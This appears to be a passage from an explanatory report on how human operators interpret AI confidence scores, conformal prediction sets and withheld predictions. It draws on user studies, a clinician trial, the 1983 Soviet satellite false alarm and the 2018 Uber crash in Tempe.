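Participants who saw novel animals rated their understanding of how the model worked higher, at an average of 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.85. They corrected errors slightly faster, in 9.1 seconds instead of 9.6, but corrected fewer of them, 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that the reliable yellow borders may have made people complacent, though they caution that such a small difference could be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to rely on the model. Some participants kept checking the green photographs even after noticing that only the yellow ones were wrong.

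No participant in this experiment saw a squirrel with a green border, the equivalent of a saturated score on a novel input. Harris and colleagues do cite earlier experiments with similar models, in which people performed worst when the model had low accuracy and high confidence.

### How confident errors damage trust

Operators who discover that a confident answer was wrong may then trust the system too little. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Lay participants saw an AI's answer and confidence score for each of 60 questions about invented facts, which nobody could know or look up. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they had won.

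The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its right answers had higher scores than most of its wrong ones. After ten such questions, some participants saw a run of wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, and then the AI went back to normal. The table shows the results for runs of different lengths. Winnings are counted from question 19, after the longest run had ended.

| Confident errors | Right judgements up to question 40 | Right judgements after question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings |
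|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | 80% | 86% | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

Participants who had seen five or more errors became better at judging the answers as the game went on, but their bets hardly recovered. By the end, those who had seen five errors were right almost as often as people who had seen none, but still bet about a fifth less. A single confident error had no significant effect on bets.

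The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions or only in trivia, participants lowered their bets on that type by 0.94 cents and on the other type by 0.53 cents. If officers react the same way, repeated false alarms from steam would make them doubt alarms from ordinary fires, which the detector recognises well.

The game probably exaggerates the effect. The errors came one after another in a session of about seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction. Participants also risked only a few cents and lost as much for a wrong judgement as they won for a right one. An officer who thinks an alarm is probably false may still respond to it, because ignoring a real fire would be far worse than responding to a false alarm.

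### People can learn to correct a misleading score

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can learn to discount misleading scores. In the study, 200 lay participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time.

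One group worked with an overconfident AI. Its right answers typically scored 88% and its wrong ones 50%, so anyone who accepted every answer above 50% would often be wrong. In the first ten trials, participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers, and 55% of their judgements were correct. In the last ten of the 50 trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers, and 87% of their judgements were correct. People with an underconfident AI learned about as well.

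A harder version reversed the scale, so that higher scores meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. Average accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%. But 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In the other versions, fewer than 15% failed.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple formula. If the screen shows confidence c, the participant's own estimate v that the answer is right follows from

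ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the participant responds to differences in confidence. Each time the participant finds out whether the AI was right, b and w both change based on the gap between that outcome (1 or 0) and v. A confident wrong answer produces a large gap and therefore a large correction.

With the overconfident AI, participants learned to distrust middling scores and to trust high ones even more. On average, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. To someone with these average values, an answer shown at 50% would seem 65% likely to be right at first and only 13% likely by the end, while an answer shown at 90% would go from 86% to 99%.

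This was the right lesson in the experiment, because wrong answers still had lower scores than right ones. Under the distribution Li and Steyvers used, the screen would have shown a score of 90% or more for only about 1 in 4,000 wrong answers. The experiment therefore did not test saturated scores on wrong answers, and the lesson would have made participants more vulnerable to them.

An officer who learns only about the score cannot tell a real fire from sunlit steam when both show 99%, and temperature scaling cannot separate them either. The officer would also have to learn something about the scene.

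### Why rare novel inputs provide little feedback

Participants in the dot experiment saw 50 answers in about nine minutes and always found out at once whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if this feedback came late or never. Operators often get late feedback or none. A patient whom a clinician sends home may develop symptoms months later and go to a different hospital. A pilot who leaves a cloud after an ice warning may never know whether there was any ice.

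Even complete feedback would help little if novel inputs are rare. Suppose an operator sees 20 answers a day at 99% confidence. As in the earlier calibration example, 1 in 500 comes from a novel input, and the detector gets all of these wrong. The operator sees a novel input about once every 25 days, so seeing 50 takes almost three and a half years. If the scores are calibrated overall, the operator also sees 200 errors on familiar inputs in that time.

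Feedback would therefore only confirm that answers marked 99% are right 99% of the time. To discover the pattern, the operator would have to notice that 50 of the 250 errors, spread over three years, have something in common. They may have little in common, since steam, welding sparks and dust look different.

Operators learn more easily from errors that come close together. If the pipe in the factory leaks every morning, the officer will soon connect the alarms with steam by the window. But this takes several false alarms, and in a cockpit or a hospital the first error may be a disaster. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results also suggest that after a run of errors, people can become wary even of answers that are still reliable.

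Trained professionals can fail to learn from contrary evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of the physicians' attitude to AI or how reliable they thought it was. The extra doses may have reinforced the mistake, since treating one group more often produces more apparent successes in that group.

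Training exercises could provide some of the missing feedback. An officer could watch recordings of steam, dust and welding sparks alongside the detector's scores, and learn the true cause after each one. The officer might see fifty cases in an hour instead of three years. The recordings would have to include plenty of real fires, or the officer might learn to dismiss every high score. This practice can prepare officers only for causes that somebody has thought to record.

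## Is a doubtful answer better than none?

When a detector is probably wrong, its designers can show the doubtful answer with its score, show a list of possible answers, or show nothing and leave the case to the operator. A doubtful answer may mislead an officer, for example by labelling a cloud of steam "fire", but showing nothing removes any help the detector could have given. Experiments with photographs and hospital cases have measured how people respond to each option.

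### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less sure. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Suppose designers want sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled inputs that were not used in training and record the network's confidence score for the correct answer to each. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cut-off. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores at or above the cut-off.

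Say the cut-off is 0.15, and a detector that names the cause of a haze gives 0.60 to fire, 0.30 to dust and 0.10 to exhaust fumes. The set is then "fire or dust". If the scores are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the set is just "fire". With n labelled inputs and an accepted error rate of α, the position of the cut-off in the ranking is

(1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

The guarantee requires the new input to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all 100 could equally well have arrived in any order. The score of its correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score reaches the cut-off, so the set contains the correct answer. The scores don't have to be calibrated.

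In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer. The word has another meaning in research on abstention, so "inclusion rate" is clearer here.

The 90% is an average over many inputs, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people misread it as a guarantee about the particular set they are looking at. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) imagine a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients, and the average would still be about 90%. In their own test on seven skin conditions, the sets met the target overall but fell short for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and exceeded it for ordinary moles.

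A set also leaves the operator to choose among its members. A doctor who sees "psoriasis or melanoma" cannot tell whether the chance of melanoma is 40% or 16%. The doctor could use a calibrated probability directly to compare harms, but Hullman and colleagues find no single best rule for acting on a set.

Sets are least useful when there are few possible answers. A yes-or-no fire alarm can produce "fire", "no fire" or both, and if it produces both, the officer learns no more than if it had abstained.

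### Why the guarantee fails on novel inputs

The haze detector has no "steam" label, so when the haze is steam, no set it produces can contain the correct answer. If it gives fire a score of 0.9975, the officer sees a set containing only "fire", with a 90% guarantee that does not apply.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that the inclusion rate can't exceed the share of inputs whose labels have already appeared in the data. In their example, the next case has a 50% chance of carrying a new label, so standard sets contain the truth at most half the time, even with a target of 90%. They therefore test whether a case may have a new label and, if so, add a "joker" to the set, a placeholder for any label not yet seen. The method assumes that new labels come from the same source as the old ones, as when a naturalist keeps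 finding rare species in one forest. Moving a detector from a dry warehouse to a factory with steam pipes breaks that assumption.

The guarantee can also fail when the right answer is on the model's list. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and the sets fell short of their target on images from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics brought the sets back to the target. This is practical for a hospital that knows its image source has changed, but it can't help with the first unfamiliar image. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that sets missed a 90% target in nearly all tests on alternative versions of ImageNet.

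Checking the overall rate may not reveal the failure. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the images were corrupted. The overall inclusion rate stayed at 90%, but the rate for standard sets fell below that on the images where the model was unreliable.

The length of a set could serve as a novelty flag if sets reliably grew on novel inputs. Some methods do produce much longer sets on such inputs. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add answers in order of confidence until their scores reach a required total. A variant, RAPS, penalizes long sets to keep them readable. According to *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), APS maintained its inclusion rate on altered images by adding many labels, while the penalty in RAPS limited this growth and lowered the rate.

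Whether a set grows also depends on the network. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, trained three networks to sort images of cervical cells into four classes. The sets grew for only one network when the researchers added noise to the images, and only for a different one when they showed the networks bone marrow cells.

High confidence in a wrong answer can also keep a set short. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier of short-lived events in the sky on types left out of its training. It labelled 10 of 11 blazars, a kind of active galaxy, as a kind of double star, with an average confidence of 0.79. For a blazar with that score, the other labels share the remaining 0.21, so any cut-off between 0.21 and 0.79 would leave only the wrong label in the set.

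A set can also be empty, because a lower target raises the cut-off and sometimes no answer reaches it. An empty set is not a reliable sign that nothing on the list fits, since familiar inputs can produce one too. With an 80% target, the simplest method that Hagos and colleagues tested gave sets averaging fewer than one label on ordinary cervical images, so some of those sets must have been empty. A lower target also allows more errors on familiar inputs.

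A failed guarantee matters because people tend to believe it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects in briefly shown photographs, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Participants had no help, the model's top three answers, or a prediction set. The two kinds of list included the correct answer nearly equally often, but participants were more accurate with sets than with the top three on every task. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with the top three.

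The screen stated how often the sets contained the right answer. When the stated rates were 94%, 92% and 98%, participants chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. This trust was justified because all the inputs were of the kind used for calibration. The same trust would be misplaced on inputs where the true rate had dropped to 50% but the screen still showed 94%.

### Labelling corrupted photographs

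In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets on photographs unfamiliar to the model. Their 600 online participants each labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels that they could search by keyword or browse as a tree. Each person had one of four displays: no help, the network's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with scores, or a RAPS set with a target of 95%. The set listed its labels in order of confidence but without scores.

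Four of each person's photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 had artificial blur, snow or frost at maximum strength. The researchers classed half of the corrupted photographs as hard because the network gave the right label a score below about 0.49. They grouped the hard ones by the length of their sets. The table shows how often participants chose the right label and how often their display contained it.

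| Display | Smaller sets: participants right | Smaller sets: right label shown | Larger sets: participants right | Larger sets: right label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% | – | 52.2% | – |
| Top answer | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 10% |
| Top ten | 36.3% | 60% | 30.1% | 20% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% | 90% |

The accuracies are estimates from a statistical model, with a margin of about five points either way. The smaller sets still had 30 labels on average, compared with 91 for the larger ones.

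On the photographs with smaller sets, showing participants a single doubtful answer was worse than giving them no help, but showing them the set of possible answers nearly doubled their accuracy compared with no help. On the photographs with larger sets, no form of help was better than none. People found these photographs easier than the others, although the network was less sure about them.

Showing the top ten answers did the most harm on the photographs with larger sets, even though the single top answer was wrong more often. A likely reason is that a list of ten looks complete. About 60% of the people who saw only the top answer used the tree of labels to look for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% of those who saw a list. People can easily reject a single wrong label and then have to search, but when they see ten they may just pick the most plausible one.

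Participants did worse with sets when the network was right. On the easy corrupted photographs, where the top answer was always correct, participants were right 89.6% of the time when shown the top answer, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with sets. Compared with the top answer, sets lowered accuracy by about 10 points on easy corrupted photographs and raised it by about 19 on hard ones, averaged over both lengths. A designer doesn't know in advance which inputs will be easy, but if these photographs are typical, the set is the better choice when more than about a third of unfamiliar inputs are hard.

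These results may not be typical, because each cell of the table is based on ten photographs, and the sets for the hard ones still contained the right label 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that the rate was around 80% when they tried other selections, but they did not test whether a long list still helps when it often lacks the right label.

On hard but uncorrupted photographs, people given sets of labels were right 74.2% of the time when the sets were smaller and 52.8% when they were larger. The paper's text gives the average set sizes as 2.6 and 19.5 labels, but its table of the photographs lists 8.0 and 51.5. If the table is correct, the results suggest that people can cope with a list of about eight labels.

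### When a list is worth showing

A simple calculation helps to explain why the list helped in one group and not in the other. Let c be the chance that the list contains the right answer, s the chance that a person picks it when it is there, and u the chance that the person would be right without help. If people choose only from the list, showing it improves accuracy when

c × s > u

For the smaller sets in the table, s is about 0.50 (45.1% / 90%) and u is 23.6%, so the list helps if it contains the right label more than 47% of the time. For the larger sets, s is about 0.57 and u is 52.2%, so the list would have to contain the right label more than 92% of the time to help. The assumption is only roughly true. On the photographs with larger sets, the top-ten list contained the right label only 20% of the time, but people were right 30.1% of the time, so at least a third of their right answers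 must have come from outside the list.

A list is therefore most useful to operators who have little idea of the answer. A duty officer with a clear camera view may recognise steam at once and gain nothing from a list of causes, but one who sees only a grey blur could gain a lot if the list includes steam.

A wrong answer can also help if it is close to the right one. On the hard, uncorrupted photographs with smaller sets, people who saw only the top answer were right about as often as people without help, but their wrong labels were closer to the correct label in the tree. Someone who sees "minivan" may look among the vehicles. Close but wrong answers are less useful in medicine, where two diseases that look alike on an X-ray may need different drugs.

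The sets for hard corrupted photographs had dozens of labels, so participants could see that the network's prediction was uncertain. The steam example differs because when a wrong label gets a saturated score, the set usually contains only that label. The operator then sees much the same thing as participants who were shown only the top answer, and they did worse than people without help on both groups of hard corrupted photographs.

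### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better for hard, unfamiliar images with large prediction sets, since people without help did as well as those shown the sets. But the participants without help never saw any predictions, so they had no reason to wonder why one was missing. An operator whose system normally gives an answer may read meaning into a missing one.

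*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the clinician trial mentioned earlier, tested this directly. The 259 participants worked in hospitals in nine US states. They treated simulated patients, based on real cases, who had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Most cases come from pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease called COPD. A patient may have more than one of these or none, and each needs its own treatment, so participants had to make three separate decisions for every patient.

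Each clinician first treated three patients without the model, then six more with it. The model gave each of the three diseases a score from 0 to 100. For three of these six patients, at least one score was likely to mislead. A random half of the clinicians saw all the scores. For the others, the screen replaced the scores likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you" and still showed the patient's other scores.

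The table covers only the decisions for which the model's score was misleading.

| | Without the model | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the misleading scores clearly did harm, since all three figures were significantly worse than without the model. Withholding them brought needless treatments back to the normal level but did not reduce missed ones, which remained significantly more common than without the model. Overall accuracy was still seven points lower than without the model, though the difference was not statistically significant.

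The researchers compared each group with the clinicians' unaided decisions, which always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later errors. But tired clinicians would probably make more errors of both kinds, and when the scores were withheld, only missed treatments increased.

The result also overstates how well a real system would do, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the study's 135 scores, and the model was right on only about a tenth of those 28. A real system has to guess which scores to withhold, and in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, about 65% of the answers the system withheld were right. Withholding right answers deprives clinicians of useful help, and this trial did not measure that loss. A real system would also leave some wrong scores on the screen, especially saturated ones.

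### What operators infer from silence

The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read the missing score as "no disease". To prevent this, they had required clinicians in the withholding group to confirm, before continuing, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Confirming this once was evidently not enough to make clinicians remember it when they had a patient's chart on the screen.

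Another explanation they offer is that the visible scores drew attention to the other diseases. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia already has a cause for the breathlessness, and may think less about heart failure when the model gives no score for it.

Both explanations fit the rise in missed treatments better than the other errors. A clinician who took silence to mean "no disease" should also have given fewer needless treatments than without the model, but the rate of needless treatment was 41%, practically the same as the 40% without the model. The 95% interval for needless treatments was wide, from 19% to 68%, so the trial could have missed a real reduction. The trial is good evidence that silence changes decisions but weaker evidence about how clinicians interpreted it.

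Experience may reduce the problem, perhaps because people who work with decision support tools learn that a missing answer does not indicate a diagnosis. Withholding raised missed treatments by 13 percentage points compared with working alone among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

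In the wildlife study described earlier, by contrast, people became more accurate when they learned that the model had deferred. They had one question to answer about each photograph, and when the prediction was hidden, they saw no other output from the model. The clinicians had to work with two scores when the third was missing. Withholding an output may therefore be safer when the system shows nothing else about the case than when it shows several other outputs.

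Clinicians also rated the cases slightly harder when the model deferred, with an average difficulty of 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without the model. They may have taken the deferral message as a sign that the case was difficult, even though it was meant to be neutral.

Operators have learned that a quiet fire alarm means no fire, so if the detector stops reporting when it is unsure, they will probably carry on with other work. The detector therefore needs to show a message when it abstains, such as "No assessment. Fire is still possible. Check the camera."

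### Choosing by the type of error

The choice of display also depends on the kind of error each one causes. Suppose clinicians face 100 decisions where the patient has the disease and 100 where the patient does not, and the model's score is misleading in all 200. At the rates in the trial, showing the scores leads to 41 missed treatments and 55 needless ones, while withholding them leads to 42 missed treatments and 41 needless ones. Withholding is better unless a missed treatment is more than 14 times as harmful as a needless one, and the difference of one missed treatment is too small to be meaningful.

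Clinicians working without the model would miss 31 treatments and give 40 needless ones. Compared with that, a system that withholds its scores causes 11 more missed treatments and doesn't reduce the needless ones. The researchers point out that in acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one. A designer who applies Chow's rule and estimates the penalty for a referral from clinicians' unaided records would set it too low, because clinicians may make more errors after a referral than when working alone.

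This gives designers a reason to remove the model entirely from a type of case it handles badly, instead of withholding its score case by case. A hospital could switch the model off for children if it was trained only on adults, and clinicians would then not expect a score for a child. This works only when someone can tell in advance, from the patient's record or the setting, that a case will be unfamiliar to the model.

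For other novel inputs, a list of causes written by people may be safer than either silence or the network's own list. When the fire detector raises a novelty flag, the screen could read "Possible causes: fire, steam, dust, welding sparks, or something else." The list can include steam even if the network can't recognise it. Keeping fire on the list makes the officer less likely to read the message as an all-clear. Like Xie and colleagues' joker, "something else" discourages the officer from settling for the most plausible item. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the trial with clinicians tested a display like this, and it still depends on the system detecting that the input is unfamiliar.

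## What the operator can check without the detector

A message such as "Check the camera" helps only if the camera can show what the detector got wrong and the operator has time to look. In 1983 a Soviet officer had some time and other evidence, and correctly rejected a satellite warning of nuclear missiles. In 2018 the sensors on a test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit and killed her, but the car did not warn the operator in the driver's seat until 0.2 seconds before impact.

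### The Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from satellites watching US missile fields. The satellite system, Oko, reported a missile launch, and within minutes the count rose to five. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system gave the alert's reliability as "highest". The alarm resembled a saturated score, although Oko used rules written by programmers, not a neural network.

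Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the likely cause. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground and low clouds. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds, above most of the absorbing air, could then have reflected sunlight that looked like the glow of missile exhausts. As with the steam in the factory, ordinary things had combined in an unfamiliar way. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, adds that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service.

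Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, gives the most careful account of what followed. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he warns that almost no documents about such accidents exist, so historians rely on memoirs and interviews. In his account, Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but Petrov still reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

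### What Petrov weighed

The small number of missiles was a major reason Petrov doubted the alarm. He had often heard in briefings that a US attack would be massive, and later said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The system was also new and had a poor reputation. The Soviet military had formally accepted it only in December 1982, and its operators knew that false alarms happened.

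The policy institute Chatham House adds that the rating made Petrov suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach its highest reliability level in those conditions. Podvig does not list this among Petrov's reasons. If so, Petrov treated very high confidence as an anomaly, which required unusual knowledge of the system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019), Petrov spent most working days fine-tuning the system's software.

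Accounts differ about the visual check. Podvig writes that the satellite's picture did not confirm the launches, while Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a check. The difference matters because the lack of visual confirmation is evidence against an attack only if the satellite had a clear view.

The radar evidence raises a similar problem. Russia Matters reports that Petrov had ten minutes to decide and was partly persuaded by the lack of radar detection. But Forden and colleagues estimate that radar could give at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 for the satellites, so it would have detected real missiles only about 15 minutes after launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) also says radar would have picked them up minutes later.

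Suppose radar detects 95% of attacks once the missiles rise above the horizon, and never reports missiles that aren't there. If the probability of an attack is 50% beforehand, an empty radar screen after that point lowers it to about 5%. An empty screen any earlier leaves it at 50%, because radar would show nothing either way. At ten minutes, Petrov may have had little independent sensor evidence and relied mainly on expectations about how a war would start.

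### Why Petrov could afford to doubt the alarm

According to Chatham House, Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50. Under the alert threshold rule given earlier, rejecting an alarm at even odds makes sense only if wrongly confirming it would be worse than wrongly rejecting it.

Soviet procedures probably met this condition. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack rather than launch on a warning alone. The General Staff's command centre would at most have transmitted a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to send a launch order later. Commanders would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If Petrov had dismissed a real attack, the country would have lost some preparation time but probably not its ability to retaliate.

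Popular accounts describe a much narrower escape. The BBC calls a retaliatory strike "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983, and Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that Petrov did not notify superiors of the alarm. Podvig finds that the computers sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, before Petrov reported it. He thinks the military would probably have recognised it as false anyway, and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Podvig's account is more convincing because it considers how Soviet launch orders worked, though the limited evidence leaves room for doubt.

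Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm would not have applied to a more realistic false alarm. Forden suggests that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. A large false alarm had already occurred in the United States in November 1979, when a training tape made command-post computers display a massive Soviet attack. The number of missiles gave officers no reason for doubt, but they cancelled the alert after checking the raw satellite data and the early-warning radars, neither of which showed an attack.

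An independent sensor is a better safeguard than an expectation, as long as the same cause can't produce errors in both. Radar is unaffected by sunlight on clouds, but a second satellite can be affected unless it looks from a different direction. The Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different type of orbit the following year, so that at least one would always have a view free of reflections.

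### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber was driving itself at about 44 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did. The software labeled her using radar at first and then lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

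| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
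| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated the object as new and usually as stationary. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software assumed the object was travelling along its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither assumption fit the woman, who was walking steadily across the road.

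Even if the software had labelled her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not include crossing the road among the goals of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have inferred a crossing from her movement, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

The NTSB's timeline gives labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores, so it does not show whether any score was saturated. The crash is still relevant because the software produced signs of uncertainty that did not reach the operator.

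At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the system's limit. In such emergencies, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it rechecked the hazard and she had a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. A sound warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

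### What the operator saw and how long she had

A tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement. In the 19 minutes before the crash, it displayed nothing that required a response. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

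Like Petrov, the operator had evidence that did not depend on the system, because she could have looked through the windscreen. But no alarm prompted her to look, as one had prompted Petrov. Investigators found that the streetlights were bright enough and that nothing blocked her view. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

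They also had opposite expectations of their systems. Petrov knew that the satellite system was unreliable. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when failures are rare. Uber's operators sometimes encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, but this evidently did not keep the Tempe operator watching the road.

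The most important difference between the two cases is what happened when the operator did nothing. Soviet missiles stayed in their silos while Petrov hesitated, whereas the car in Tempe kept travelling at about 20 metres per second with its operator looking at her phone.

A full stop at maximum braking would have taken 2.1 seconds. A warning 5.2 seconds before impact, when the label first changed, would have left the operator 3.1 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. A warning at 2.6 seconds would have left only half a second, although braking later could still have slowed the car and given the woman more time to get clear.

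Volvo had already fitted the car with a separate safety system that could do this, but its collision warning and automatic braking both switched off when Uber's software was driving. The companies were concerned that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, it avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a test-track reconstruction by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the same model of car also avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

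### What the four displays might have told them

The table is inferred from the two incidents. Neither operator had any of these displays, except for Oko's reliability rating, which resembled a confidence score.

| Display | Petrov, 1983 | Tempe operator, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The "highest" rating already suggested near certainty. A figure based on earlier alarms would have been close to 0%. | A score for "vehicle" or "bicycle" would not have shown whether the object would cross. A collision probability would probably have stayed low until about 1.5 seconds. |
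| Novelty flag | "Unusual Sun position. Reflections possible." | "Unknown object ahead", as early as 5.2 seconds. |
| Abstention | "No assessment. Check radar." | "Take over", as early as 4.2 seconds, when the label changed again. |
| Ensemble disagreement | Probably none among programs using the same satellite's data. A satellite at a different angle might have disagreed. | "Sensors disagree about object ahead", as early as 5.2 seconds. |

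A probability would have had limited value in either case. No US attack had ever occurred, so every earlier attack alarm had been false. A display based on that record would have supported Petrov's decision, but it would also have shown nearly 0% during a real attack. In Tempe, the operator would have needed the probability of a collision, and the software's mistaken path predictions would have kept that estimate low.

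A novelty flag might have helped Petrov more, because the positions of the Sun and the satellite are predictable. Designers could have added a simple rule to warn of possible reflections, but only if they had foreseen the problem. A general novelty measure might have missed the reflections if they looked enough like a missile's exhaust.

Agreement among similar sources could have misled Petrov by making a false alarm look independently confirmed. Chatham House reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the original warning, but this is hard to reconcile with the account by Forden and colleagues, in which one satellite was on watch at the time and caused the alarm.

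In Tempe, a useful warning had to be audible, because the operator was not looking at the tablet or the road. It also had to be rare enough for her to take it seriously. The software may change its labels for many harmless objects, so a warning at every change could soon become a nuisance. Designers could limit warnings to objects close to the car's path, but the software did not predict that the pedestrian would be there until 1.5 seconds before impact.

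Abstention also works differently in a moving car. In 1983, the system could have withheld its assessment while people checked other evidence. In Tempe, the software withheld braking for one second while the car kept moving. To abstain safely, the car would have had to slow down while the operator worked out what was ahead.

Uber later changed how the car responded to danger rather than relying on the operator to notice it sooner. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking in time to avoid her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, though it was testing at no more than 25 mph at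 the time.
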